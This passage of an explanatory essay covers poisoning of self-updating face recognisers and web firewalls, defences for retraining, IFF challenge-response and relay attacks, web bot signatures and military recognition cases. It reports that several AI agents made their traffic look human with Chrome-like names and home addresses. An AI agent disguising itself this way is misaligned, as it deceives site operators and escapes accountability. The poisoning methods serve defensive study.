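Face recognition offers a more direct case, because some systems automatically add new pictures of their owner to the stored samples, called the template. In *Biometric Backdoors*, Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) simulated an attacker who has one photograph of the victim and can stand in front of the victim's camera. The attacker wears glasses with a printed pattern, which brings the recognition network's measurements of the attacker's face close enough to the victim's for the system to accept the picture and store it. Because the template now includes that picture,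 the next pair of glasses can change the measurements less and still be accepted.

The researchers added the glasses to photographs by computer, for 1,000 pairs of attacker and victim. Each template began with ten pictures of the victim. They counted an attack as successful once the system accepted at least half of the attacker's pictures without glasses. These results are for one of the three networks they tested, when the attacker knew the network.

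| How the system judges a new face | Success after 1 attempt | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average of the template | 1% | 9% | 77% |
| The same, with recent pictures counting more | 6% | 55% | 95% |
| Distance from the closest picture in the template | 40% | 93% | 95% |

Giving recent pictures more weight helps a system keep up with a beard or an ageing face, but here it also raised the attacker's success after three attempts from 9% to 55%. The last row shows a different weakness, in a rule that looks for the closest match. A planted picture moves an average only slightly, but this rule immediately accepts any picture close to the planted one. It also still accepts pictures close to the old ones, so the victim notices nothing.

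In general, the attack hardly changed how often the systems rejected their owners. This is a problem for Kloft and Laskov's safeguard, which relies on false rejections to reveal the attack. Lovisotto and colleagues instead checked the direction of successive updates, because planted pictures all pull the template towards the same attacker. Their check detected more than 99% of attacks no later than the second planted picture. It also flagged about 7% of genuine updates, and about 14% when the owner had put on glasses or sunglasses. The simulated attackers did not know about the check. An attacker who did might let the owner unlock the device between visits, so that genuine updates separated the planted ones.

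An attacker who had to practise on a different network succeeded in only about 15% of cases, mostly because the system never accepted the disguised pictures. A recogniser that is hard to mimic is therefore also harder to poison, since it must accept a first mimic before the poisoning can begin.

### A firewall that learns what is normal

*WAPP* (2026) describes a case where far fewer planted examples were enough. The system is a web firewall, which inspects requests before they reach a website. It learns from live traffic what each form field normally contains, then blocks anything else. For each test, the researchers trained it on 990 honest requests and on planted ones that an existing firewall had let through. They then sent ten attacks to the username field of a practice website.

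| Planted share of training requests | Attacks admitted | The study's grade |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | Resilient |
| 0.2% | 17% | Degraded |
| 0.5% | 50% | Broken |
| 1% or more | 100% | Broken |

In Kloft and Laskov's model, a 0.5% share of planted examples could move the average by only 0.005 radii. The average and the firewall's rule respond differently because they summarise their data differently. The unfiltered firewall could learn to allow a punctuation mark because a handful of requests contained it, and an attack that needs that mark would then pass. In the invented example of 10,000 arrivals, foes make up 0.95% of those the recogniser accepts. Retraining on the accepted arrivals would barely move an average, but a similar share was enough to ruin the firewall's rule.

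A defender can therefore gain a great deal by requiring more support for each thing the rule learns. The firewall's designers tested seven filters on a separate, synthetic set of 1,080 honest and 116 planted requests. Their resilience score, from 0% to 100%, combines the share of attacks admitted with the share of learned rules that admitted at least one attack. Using all seven filters raised the score from 53% to 90%, while an older method of profiling requests scored 62%.

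The most useful filter allowed a punctuation mark in a field only if at least 90% of the observed values contained it. Without it, the other six filters reached 77%. That filter and one that dropped requests an existing firewall had flagged reached 91% without the others. If no honest request contains the mark, an opponent who puts it in every request has to send nine for every honest one to pass the 90% filter. The researchers also simulated an attacker who spread requests over 60 addresses and more than 12 hours to pass the other filters. The attacker's chosen mark never appeared in more than half the values, so the rule never learned to allow it.

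This protection also leads the rule to reject legitimate requests. On the username field, the default filters kept out every attack even when 10% of the training requests were planted, but the resulting rule blocked 12 of 15 legitimate usernames. On a free-text comment field, it blocked every legitimate value. The gain from 53% to 90% came with a false rejection rate of only 2%, but the collection used contained no free text rich in punctuation. Filters of this kind suit a field with a fixed format, such as an order number, much better than a free-text field.

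### What the theory can guarantee

Research on online learning, in which a rule updates as each example arrives, has begun to provide guarantees against opponents who adapt. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, consider one who sees every update before choosing the next planted example. They calculate an upper limit on the damage such an opponent can do in the long run, whatever its strategy. The designer can then choose the settings of the learning program to minimise

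ordinary loss + κ × guaranteed worst-case loss

where κ states how much the designer cares about the worst case. The settings include the weight of each new example, which plays the part of 1/n in the earlier formulas, and the amount of random noise the program adds to each update. So far the researchers have computed these limits for averages and for linear rules with two classes.

Their model requires planted examples to come from a fixed set of allowed values, which suggests screening the training data with a frozen copy of the original rule. In Kloft and Laskov's attack, the screening rule moves along with the data. With a frozen rule, every training example lies within one radius of the original average, and so does any average of them. In the aircraft example, the average could never exceed 220 km/h and the updated rule could never accept anything above 240, even if the enemy sent every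 new example. The defender would need some other way to admit friends that have changed by more than that.

In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) ask when a rule trained on successive batches of data will still approach the best possible rule despite data poisoning. They study learning programs that penalise large changes from the previous version.

| Attack | Can a defence guarantee that learning converges? |
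|---|---|
| A fixed share of batches, shifted in a consistent direction | No |
| A fixed share of batches, with unlimited random noise | No |
| A limited number of batches, changed in any way | Yes, with a check on successive updates |
| A fixed share of batches, with limited noise and no consistent shift | Yes |

A patient mimic belongs in the first row, where the planted shift is statistically indistinguishable from a legitimate one. A penalty strong enough to block it would also stop the rule from following legitimate changes in its friends' signals. The choice of memory length involves the same conflict. The negative result shows that in some cases no penalty of this kind works, but it does not show how large the damage is. With a fixed share of planted examples, Kloft and Laskov's average never returns to its starting point either, but the error stays small if the share is small.

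The check in the third row is meant to tell whether a large update comes from a poisoned new batch or from a clean batch correcting a rule that earlier poison had already moved. Hu and Duan compare two successive updates in a way that cancels the effect of everything before them, so only the last two batches can trigger the alarm. Their opponent wants to make the rule worse overall, whereas a mimic wants to get one particular foe in and would prefer everything else to work normally.

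Adversarial training prepares a rule for disguised foes, but it does not reliably protect against planted examples. In tests reported in *Online AutoML* (Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang, 2026), it helped some classifiers and damaged others. One classifier was right only 11% of the time on clean data after adversarial training, compared with 94% without it.

### A safe update procedure

For each update, these results support a sequence of precautions that each stop a different attack, although none of the studies tested the whole sequence.

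1. Quarantine new examples instead of learning from each one as it arrives. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing them until there are enough to estimate the false rejection rate, for example for 24 hours. This stops an attack that advances with every arrival. All the examples in a batch face the same version of the rule, so no single update can move an average by more than one radius. The delay also gives hostile newcomers time to reveal themselves by their conduct.

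2. Label the examples using evidence that the rule does not use. Random audits of accepted arrivals can supply some of these labels. Windows Hello, according to Lovisotto and colleagues, asks for a PIN or password before it updates a stored face. This stops a mimic's acceptance from counting as proof that it is a friend. The check doesn't have to be perfect. If 10% of the new examples are planted and the check removes nine in ten of those, the furthest the opponent can move the average falls from 0.11 radii to 0.011.

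3. Limit how much each source can contribute, and require several sources before the rule learns anything new. This stops a flood from one sender. It does little against an opponent with many identities, and in the firewall study a cap on requests per address added nothing. The limit works better when it counts something expensive. An enemy can rent a thousand internet addresses more easily than it can obtain a thousand aircraft.

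4. Run every new version on a fixed reference test, and compare it with the first approved version as well as the latest. This stops slow poisoning. If the defender tolerates an extra percentage point of false acceptance at each update, and compares only successive versions, twenty updates can add twenty points without failing once.

5. Release the new version in stages. At first it should run beside the old one without making decisions, while experts examine the newcomers that it would accept and the old version refuses. It can then take over at a few sites before the rest. This can expose a planted pattern that the reference test doesn't contain, and limits the harm if nobody spots it. An opponent may wait for the full release before using the pattern, so the comparison should continue afterwards.

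6. Keep every earlier version, with a record of the examples that trained it, so that the defender can roll back. This stops a successful poisoning from lasting. Restoring the old rule is not enough, because the next retraining would use the same planted examples. The defender also has to remove them, along with anything else from the same source.

The stored examples need their own protection. Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, tested a network monitor that reuses a store of old examples at every update so that it doesn't forget old attacks. Changing the labels in the store cut the monitor's accuracy from 99.95% to 0.53%, which any operator would notice. Planting a pattern in the timing of data packets was much harder to notice because overall accuracy stayed above 97%, even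 though the monitor misjudged 95% to 100% of the traffic that carried the pattern. Only a few people should be able to change the store or the reference test, and the retraining program should not be able to change either.

A defender who cannot take every step should start with independent labels. Quarantine, source limits and staged release mostly make poisoning slower or more expensive, and an opponent with enough patience and money can outlast them. The attack depends on examples being recorded as friendly because they look friendly, and independent labels prevent that.

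## Asking for proof of identity instead of recognising appearance

Every recogniser described so far judges newcomers by signals that a foe can try to copy. Authentication instead requires a newcomer to prove its identity with something only a friend holds, such as a secret key. Air forces have worked on this, which they call identification friend or foe (IFF), since the first radars. Their enemies repeatedly copied the friendly signal or found another use for it.

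### From a bigger blip to a coded reply

Early radar showed friendly and hostile aircraft as the same kind of blip. In July 1940, German bombers began to join formations of British bombers returning from night raids, and British radar operators mistook them for British aircraft. The Royal Air Force was already developing a remedy, Mark II, which came into wide use at the end of that year. A set in the aircraft amplified the radar pulse and sent it back, which enlarged the blip. A motorised switch made the blip grow and shrink, so operators could distinguish it from the steady blip of a large aircraft. But the reply contained no secret, so an enemy with an amplifier tuned to the radar could have sent it too.

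The German FuG 25a Erstling, in service from 1941, sent a coded reply. Ground crews inserted mechanical keys to select a ten-bit code, which changed every day. An impostor therefore had to learn the day's code, though overhearing one genuine reply would have been enough.

Erstling was also weak because it answered anyone who sent the right kind of pulse. In the summer of 1944, British Mosquito aircraft began to carry a device called Perfectos, which triggered the German sets and used their replies to find the German aircraft. German crews were soon ordered to keep their sets off until they approached their bases. Tired crews forgot to switch the sets back on, and German gunners shot down some of their aircraft.

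*Protocols*, a chapter of a security engineering textbook (Anderson, 2020), describes decrypted messages from January 1944 showing that the Germans were tracking British and American bombers at twice the normal radar range by triggering their IFF sets. Some experts wanted to abandon IFF, because one pilot who left his set on over enemy territory could give away a formation of hundreds.

Mark X, introduced in the early 1950s, could send a four-digit number, but it still answered any properly formed question. Its successor, Mark XII, added a cryptographic mode in which the aircraft checks that the question is genuine before answering. According to Anderson, each question contains a 32-bit encrypted challenge, and the interrogator typically sends 250 different ones per second. An enemy cannot make up a valid question but can record and replay one. Around 2016, most NATO countries began moving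 to a newer cryptographic mode, Mode 5.

### Challenge and response

The method behind the cryptographic modes is called challenge and response. In its simplest form it has four steps.

1. Before the flight, ground crews load the same secret key K into the interrogator on the ground and the transponder, the device in the aircraft that replies.
2. The interrogator picks a random number N and transmits it. This is the challenge.
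3. The transponder encrypts N with K and sends back the result, written {N}K.
4. The interrogator does the same calculation and compares the two results. If they match, whoever computed the reply had the key.

A recorded reply rarely works because it answers an old challenge. Suppose challenges are random 32-bit numbers and an impostor records 250 exchanges a second for an hour. It then has the answers to 900,000 of about 4.3 billion possible challenges, so it has about a 1 in 4,800 chance of being able to answer the next one.

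Until the mid-1990s, remote car keys just broadcast a serial number, and thieves used devices called grabbers to record and replay it. Manufacturers doubled the length of the number from 16 to 32 bits and advertised more than four billion codes. Anderson points out that this did nothing to stop grabbers, because each car still had only one or two codes.

A device that can only transmit can prove its identity in a similar way by encrypting a number it never reuses, provided the receiver keeps a record of the numbers it has received. One early South African electricity meter checked only that each prepayment code differed from the last one, so customers could buy two cheap codes and alternate between them indefinitely.

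The limit set by total variation distance also applies to replies. A friend always replies correctly, while a foe guessing a k-bit reply is right with probability 1/2ᵏ, so the distance between their replies is 1 − 1/2ᵏ. At 20 bits, this is within a millionth of the maximum of 1. A foe can copy a radio fingerprint more accurately by recording more friendly transmissions, but recordings don't help it against a sound cipher, so it has to steal the key or get a friend to answer for it.

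### Stolen keys and borrowed answers

An enemy who captures a transponder with a valid key can pass as a friend. During the Second World War, many IFF sets carried explosive charges so that crews could destroy them before capture. Changing the key every day limits the damage, because a captured key works only until the next change.

Giving each device its own key also helps. In Anderson's example, a garage calculates each parking token's key by encrypting the token's number under a master key. A thief who drills into one token can copy only that token. Volkswagen instead used the same master keys for millions of cars, so extracting one key exposed all of them. Between 2005 and 2015, researchers or thieves broke all the main remote-entry and immobiliser systems, helped by weak ciphers, short keys and poor key management.

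An impostor doesn't need the key if it can pass the challenge to someone who has it. In one version of this attack, a fighter challenges an enemy bomber, which sends the same challenge to the fighter's own wingman and returns the wingman's answer. The designer can prevent this by making each aircraft encrypt its name together with the challenge, so the pilot can tell that the answer came from the wingman, not the bomber.

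The best-known story of this kind is Anderson's "MIG-in-the-middle". A South African air force officer told him that in the late 1980s, Cuban MiGs waited in southern Angola until South African bombers were attacking a target there, then flew openly into the South African air defences. The MiGs relayed each IFF challenge to Angolan batteries, which transmitted it to one of the bombers. The batteries and MiGs then relayed the bomber's valid reply back to the South African defences.

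After Anderson published the story, a former officer of South Africa's communications security agency told him that the country's IFF did not yet use cryptography and was always off over enemy territory. Any trick must therefore have been more primitive. Others told Anderson that similar tricks mattered in Korea, Vietnam and the Middle East. The story is useful for explaining how a relay attack works, but it is poor evidence that this attack happened.

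Relay attacks on cars are much better documented. With keyless entry, the car sends a challenge and unlocks when the owner's key answers. Thieves put one relay near the key, by the front door of the house, and another beside the car, and the relays pass the challenge and answer between the car and the key. Anderson reports that vehicle thefts in the UK rose by 56% in 2017, after years of decline. About half of the high-value thefts seem to have involved equipment plugged into the car's diagnostic port, so relays were not the only cause.

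### Limiting relays by time

A relay takes time because radio waves travel at the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. Distance bounding uses this to limit how far away the holder of the key can be. If the reply arrives a time t after the challenge, and the transponder needs at least t₀ to compute it, then

distance to the key ≤ c × (t − t₀) / 2

where c is the speed of light. The division by two allows for the journey out and back. Anderson's example is a reply within 20 milliseconds, which shows that somebody with the key is within about 2,000 miles.

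An air defence system can compare the distance calculated from the reply time with the distance its radar measures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aircraft is 60 km away. If it answers the challenge itself, the signal takes 0.4 milliseconds to travel there and back, plus computing time. If it is a foe relaying the challenge to a friend 200 km further on, the signal travels an extra 400 km and the reply arrives 1.3 milliseconds late. If the system tolerates a delay of only 0.01 milliseconds, the friend has to be within 1.5 km of the foe for the relay to work.

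If some transponders take a millisecond longer than others to reply, the time limit has to allow for the slowest, and a relay to a fast one can use the spare millisecond to cover 150 km. For a car, one spare microsecond covers 150 metres, enough to reach a key in the hall. Anderson therefore recommends a new kind of radio, ultrawideband, which measures the distance to the key to within 10 cm. He also mentions a simpler fix, a key that stops answering when it is not moving. However, one of his friends left such a key on the car seat while she carried her child indoors, and the car locked her out.

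Distance bounding doesn't stop a foe that is close to a real friend, as the German bombers were in 1940. Narrow radio beams make it harder for one aircraft to answer for another in a different direction. Neither method helps if the foe carries a captured transponder, because the key is then on the aircraft being challenged.

### What a reply and a silence prove

A valid reply proves only that somebody used the key. To conclude that a friendly aircraft replied, the interrogator must assume that every copy of the key is in working equipment in friendly hands and that nobody relayed the exchange. Even then, the pilot may have changed sides or a hijacker may be giving the orders, so an aircraft identified as friendly still needs to be watched.

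Silence proves even less, because friends fail to reply for many reasons.

- The transponder may be faulty or badly adjusted. Mark I, the experimental set before Mark II, gave a usable signal only about half the time.
- The enemy may be jamming the radio. Jamming can't produce a valid reply, but it can stop friends from sending or receiving one.
- The crew may have switched the set off to avoid giving away their position.
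- The aircraft may never have had a set. Few British fighters carried one in the Battle of Britain, and many light civil aircraft have none today. An ally may have a set but not the current key.

The more reliably friends reply, the more strongly silence suggests a foe. In the earlier invented example of 9,800 friends and 200 foes, suppose that 95% of friends reply and no foe can. The silent arrivals are then 490 friends and 200 foes, so 29% of them are foes. A defender who attacked every silent arrival would attack more than two friends for every foe.

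Attacking a silent arrival would be risky even if 99.9% of friends replied, which would make a silent arrival a foe 95% of the time. The failures that matter most affect many friends at once. If a squadron's ground crew loads yesterday's key, all of its aircraft go silent together, and the 95% no longer applies. A defender can't count on noticing this before the first shot.

### Friend, foe or unknown

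Authentication can confirm friends but can't identify foes, so the decision needs a third outcome.

| Outcome | Evidence required | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | A valid reply to a fresh challenge, on time and from the right direction | Admit, and keep watching its conduct |
| Foe | Positive evidence of hostility, such as an attack or a reliable identification by other means | Refuse or defend against it |
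| Unknown | Anything else, including silence, jamming and a wrong reply | Hold it and find out more |

A wrong reply belongs in the last row because it may come from a friend with an outdated key.

The cost of holding an arrival determines when it is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that the arrival is a foe, and measure all costs in refused friends. If admitting a foe costs C and holding anyone for a further check costs h, then

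expected cost of admitting = p × C

expected cost of refusing = 1 − p

cost of holding = h

With C = 10 and h = 0.2 (invented numbers), holding has the lowest expected loss when p is between 2% and 80%. The silent arrivals above, at 29%, are well inside that range. This assumes that the further check gives the right answer. If refusal means shooting down an aircraft, a mistake can't be undone, so the defender should require much stronger evidence before refusing.

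While an arrival is on hold, the defender can take several steps.

- Challenge it again, preferably over another channel. If one exchange in ten fails at random, two in a row fail only once in a hundred, but a dead transponder fails every time.
- Look for evidence that doesn't depend on the transponder, such as a flight plan, a roster, a voice call or a visual inspection by another aircraft.
- Limit the harm it could do. Controllers can direct an aircraft away from a city, and a computer can run an unknown program in a sandbox.
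- Set a deadline, and decide beforehand what will happen when it passes. An operator with thirty seconds left is badly placed to weigh the costs.

### How a lenient fallback lets mimics in

If a recogniser uses appearance to classify anyone who doesn't answer the challenge, a foe that can't answer can stay silent and mimic a friend, as it would have done without authentication.

The table continues the same example, in which 100 of the 200 foes can mimic friends and 95% of friends reply. It covers the case where no foe has a key or a relay. The stricter threshold is the earlier one that refuses 5% of friends and makes mimicry not worthwhile for foes.

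| Invented example | Foes admitted | Friends refused or held |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance only, present threshold | 93 | 98 |
| Valid reply, or appearance at the present threshold | 93 | about 5 |
| Valid reply, or appearance at the stricter threshold | 6 | about 25 |
| Valid reply only, with all others held | 0 | 490 |

In the second row, authentication keeps most friends from being refused but doesn't stop any foes. Its main benefit is in the third row, where the stricter threshold turns away about 25 friends instead of 490 because it applies only to those who didn't reply. Authentication therefore lets the defender be much stricter about appearance, and is of little use if the defender stays lenient.

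An opponent can use jamming to push the defender back towards leniency. If jamming silences half the friends, the stricter threshold refuses 245 of them and the last policy holds 4,900. Controllers under that much pressure may loosen the rule, so the defender should decide in advance how strict the fallback will be during jamming.

Bank cards show how opponents choose the weaker check. European banks moved from magnetic strips to chips in the 2000s, but they kept the strips on their cards for use in countries without chip readers. Thieves could therefore use a copied strip at cash machines in those countries without breaking the chip. According to Anderson, one British gang tapped card readers at perhaps 200 filling stations, filmed customers entering their PINs, and made magnetic-strip copies for use abroad. Fraud on European cards rose for several years after the move to chips.

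### Signed requests on the web

Websites are starting to make a similar change. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* that 57.4% of web requests are automated. Sites have mostly used a request's network address and its User-Agent, a line of text in which a program names itself, to guess who sent it. Anyone can enter a different name there, and dishonest programs often claim to be Google's crawler.

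*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. Six of them used Chrome-like names and home or local network addresses, which made their traffic look human. Only one of the 30, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests.

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes Web Bot Auth, the proposed standard for signing. An agent's operator makes signatures with a private key, and websites need only the matching public key to check them. Breaking into a website therefore doesn't let an attacker impersonate the agent.

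1. The operator publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
2. The agent signs each request. The signature covers at least the name of the website, the address of the public key, and the times when the signature was made and expires.
3. The website fetches the public key, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature.

This saves a round trip because the website doesn't have to send a challenge first, but it also weakens the protection against replay. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. Until a signature expires, anyone who observes a request that meets only the minimum requirements can reuse its signature for any page on the same site. An agent can limit reuse to one page by signing the exact page as well, and a site can ask for a new signature that includes a random number, which restores challenge and response. If a key is stolen, the operator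 can remove it from the published list, but a website may continue to accept it until its stored copy of the list expires.

Meunier and Major distinguish three results of checking a signature: verified, invalid, and unverified, which means the website couldn't get enough information to decide. A verified signature shows which published key signed the request, but not that the agent is harmless or that anyone authorised what it is doing. They also write that a website can't infer anything about the sender from a missing signature. That is nearly true while few senders sign, but it would be less true for an agent whose operator had announced that it signs every request.

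Adoption was at an early stage in 2026. On 1 September, Meunier and Major's text was still a working-group draft of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* reports that Google signs some requests from its Google-Agent and advises sites to keep relying mainly on network addresses and similar checks. Akamai's *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication* explains that the network company already checks signatures for its customers, who decide whether to allow, delay or block the verified agents. Cloudflare, another network company, has a directory of more than 800 known bots and agents, whether or not they sign their requests.

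Signing is also voluntary, so a program that imitates a person in a Chrome browser can leave its requests unsigned, and the site has to guess what it is, as before. Meunier and Major advise sites never to trust a signature they can't verify, and to handle such a request with their existing checks. As in the second row of the table, signatures make honest agents easier to admit, but sites still need their other checks to catch a mimic that doesn't sign.

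A signature also identifies the agent's operator, not the person giving the orders. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (November 2026) proposes a framework to address this. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* recounts Cloudflare's example of Ezra, a personal assistant who runs errands for four clients. If one client uses her to guess a bank password, the bank can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three. The framework would let a site tell an agent's users apart without making them reveal who they are. As of November 2026, its backers were still forming a working group to develop it.

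## Recognising vehicles and drones in war

The software on a drone hunting supply trucks behind enemy lines has to identify them by appearance, because no driver there will answer a challenge. Air traffic controllers, by contrast, can hold an aircraft that doesn't answer and check it another way. Armies publish very little about how well such drone software works, and most of the public information comes from news reports, official accident inquiries and vendors.

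### Striped trucks

In 2026 Ukraine stepped up its drone strikes on Russian supply vehicles, up to 200 km behind the front. One of the drones is the Hornet, a US-made polystyrene aircraft that reportedly costs $6,000. According to RFE/RL, an operator reportedly selects an object, which the software may already have flagged, and the drone then flies into it. That June, photographs appeared of Russian trucks painted with zebra stripes, apparently to confuse the software.

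Nobody outside the programme knows exactly what the software has learned to recognise. Geert De Cubber, who works on autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that forest-green paint and the "Z" that Russia uses as an invasion symbol would be obvious cues. If he is right, the drones rely on signals that the Russians could easily change by repainting their vehicles.

De Cubber expects the stripes to affect any detector whose training images didn't include them. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin agrees and thinks the paint may work better than many people realise, because a striped truck no longer looks like the trucks in the training data.

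This is concealment rather than mimicry of a friend. Painting a military truck as a bread van would be mimicry. Concealment is enough here because the drone flags only vehicles that it matches to a known foe. Ukraine could have the software flag every unfamiliar vehicle instead, but civilians use the same roads. De Cubber gives the example of a detector trained on military buses, which nobody would want to generalise to school buses.

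Developers can respond by retraining the classifier, but Humphreys estimates that this would take thousands of images of striped vehicles, and the Russians could then change the pattern. How much the paint helps them depends on how quickly each side adapts. In a hypothetical case where developers need 20 days to collect images and retrain, and the Russians repaint every 30 days, each pattern would work for two-thirds of the time. If the developers needed only 5 days, it would work for one-sixth of the time. The developers also have an advantage of scale, because they can send one update to every drone, while the Russians have to repaint each truck by hand.

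Once the developers have labelled images, the stripes could even help them, because civilian lorries don't have any. Van Etten's *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage* provides some experimental support for this. Van Etten took ten published patterns designed to hide objects from detection software and pasted them digitally onto satellite images. A detector trained to find the patterns themselves scored an F1 of 0.999 on 1,029 test images. But the test used the same ten patterns as the training, so it doesn't show whether the detector would find a new one. It also didn't include photographs of real painted objects taken through haze.

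How well the stripes work in the field is unknown, because no one has published the share of striped and plain trucks that the drones flag or hit. Brave1, a Ukrainian initiative that develops military technology, told RFE/RL that both sides keep adapting and declined to discuss specifics. It also said that a human authorises every strike, and Humphreys points out that a human easily sees through the disguise. The stripes could therefore fool the software without saving the truck, if an operator spots it on the video. A later photograph showed a truck with black-and-white swirls instead of stripes. The Russians might have been responding to a retrained detector, or another unit might simply have chosen a different pattern.

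Russia had tried something similar with aircraft. In 2023, photographs showed valuable planes parked with tyres on their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said in 2024 that the tyres made it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane. This matters when choosing recognition signals, because tyres were apparently enough to disturb the measurement of a plane's outline, even though the outline seems like something a plane can't do without.

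### Decoys that look armed

Russia also launches decoys that it wants Ukraine to recognise as foes. Since 2024 its attacks have included unarmed foam Gerbera drones and wooden Parodiya drones. Both carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar waves back toward their source, so that a small drone returns an echo much like that of an armed Shahed. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) cites media reports that decoys made up half of the swarms, though an article it links to, from the Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform, puts the share at about 40%.

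A decoy costs less than $10,000, according to Maurin, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs between several hundred thousand and several million dollars. He says this imbalance led Ukraine to develop cheaper interceptors, such as the $2,500 Sting drone. Ukraine has also built its own decoy, the Spectr, to exhaust Russian air defences.

A cheap interceptor can substitute for better recognition because it makes shooting down decoys affordable. In a hypothetical attack by 100 drones, half of them decoys, a defender using missiles at $500,000 each would spend $25 million shooting down the decoys, even if every missile hit. The decoys would have cost Russia at most $500,000 in total. With Stings, again assuming every one hit, the defender would spend $125,000 on the decoys.

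The price also changes how sure the defender needs to be. If p is the probability that a drone is armed, firing is worthwhile when

p × damage from an armed drone > price of the interceptor

If an armed drone would do $1 million of damage (again an invented figure), a $500,000 missile is worth firing only when p is above 50%. If half the swarm are decoys, the defender only breaks even on average by firing. A Sting is worth launching whenever p is above 0.25%, so the defender can afford to shoot at everything, whether the share of decoys is 40% or 50%. In practice, interceptors miss and a crew can launch only so many at once, so some ability to tell armed drones from decoys is still useful.

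It would be risky for Ukrainian crews to rely completely on telling decoys from armed drones. If they learned to let Russia's Gerbera decoys pass, Russia could put a warhead in one. That Gerbera would then be a mimic, an armed drone that gets through because it looks harmless.

Maurin argues that deception should now target the whole automated chain of sensors and classifiers as well as the enemy commander. He has fought at Pokrovsk and founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest. The deception he saw succeed fooled people. In January 2025 he made a fake radio call from a command post, pretending to be in a trench that his side might already have lost. Two minutes later a drone's thermal camera showed Russian soldiers coming out to search the trench. He calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He also expects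 a system trained on confirmed examples to label a known fake correctly, so a new decoy may work for only a short time.

Armies are investing in deception. *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the US Army's new concept of operations makes deception a primary task for uncrewed vehicles. The concept is a plan, so it provides no evidence about what deceives recognisers.

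### The attack on Tower 22

Well-documented recent cases of a foe passing as a friend are hard to find. The most promising candidate was the drone that hit Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, on 28 January 2024, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70.

The next day, Baldor and Madhani (2024) reported in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* that the base might have confused the attacking drone with an American drone returning at the same time. Their sources, two anonymous officials describing preliminary accounts, said this was why nobody had tried to shoot the attacking drone down.

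Within ten days, a preliminary military investigation had instead concluded that the base never detected the drone, probably because it flew too low for an old radar, according to The Intercept's *American Base in Jordan Where Drone Killed 3 U.S. Troops* (2024). An airman who had served there said the radar was broken 80% of the time.

The Army's full investigation contradicts both accounts in part. The Washington Post obtained a heavily redacted copy, and Stars and Stripes (2025) republished its article. At 5:30 a.m. the operations centre crew was watching an American drone landing, and the base's powerful surveillance camera was also pointed at it. A minute later the radar showed an unknown object approaching from the south. Nobody assessed it or ordered people to take cover, and it exploded in the living quarters four minutes later.

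The investigators blamed a failure to assess the object, and did not report in their published findings that anyone had identified it as the returning drone. Crew members recalled two objects they had taken for birds or thought too distant to matter. The radars did not classify what they detected, so no automatic recogniser was involved. The early claim that mistaken identity stopped the crew from shooting looks doubtful, because the base's only defences against drones were electronic. Army Central had turned down the base's request for a system that could shoot drones down.

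The friendly drone mattered because it distracted the crew. The article raises the possibility that the attackers knew a landing would occupy the crew and timed their drone to match. If so, they exploited the friendly drone's presence without copying any of its signals, and a more accurate recogniser would not have helped much. The crew needed a rule for responding to unknown objects. Ordering everyone into the bunkers would have meant only some lost sleep for 350 people, so it would have been worth doing even if most such alarms turned out to be birds. The Army's own remedies were shorter night shifts, more leadership and more training.

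### Friends taken for foes

The opposite error is much easier to document. Ukrainian troops sometimes shoot down their own drones because they can't tell which side a drone belongs to. ITnews, relaying a Business Insider report, quotes a representative of the Ukrainian company Frontline Robotics on the working rule that it is better to shoot down anything that looks like a drone and is flying at you from less than 100 metres away.

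Shooting down drones that troops can't identify makes sense, because destroying a friendly one by mistake wastes a cheap drone, while letting an enemy one through may kill several people. Troops also have little time to decide, since a drone flying at an assumed 20 metres per second covers 100 metres in five seconds. Ukraine tries to reduce the number of uncertain cases with Delta, a system that helps troops keep track of their own drones. There is no public count of how many friendly drones troops destroy under this rule.

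The same error is far more expensive with crewed aircraft. On 2 March 2026, during the American campaign against Iran, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) also says that Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists four F-15Es destroyed in the campaign, three of them by friendly fire.

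Accounts of who fired differ. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait* (2026) reported three days after the incident that most observers suspected a Patriot missile battery. The Wall Street Journal's sources blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot who fired three missiles, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026). Reuters could not verify this, according to a Greek report, Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*. Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (2026) reports that specialists who later studied images of the incident concluded that an F/A-18 had hit at least one of the aircraft. It adds that the reasons for the misidentification were still not fully public as of late September.

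New Lines Magazine presents the incident as a warning about AI, but no public evidence shows that a machine-learning recognition system made the decision. The article more usefully raises the question of whether all three transponders failed to reply or the Kuwaiti side failed to receive the replies. If identification codes played any part, a shared cause, such as a wrong code or a faulty receiver, is much more likely than three separate transponder failures.

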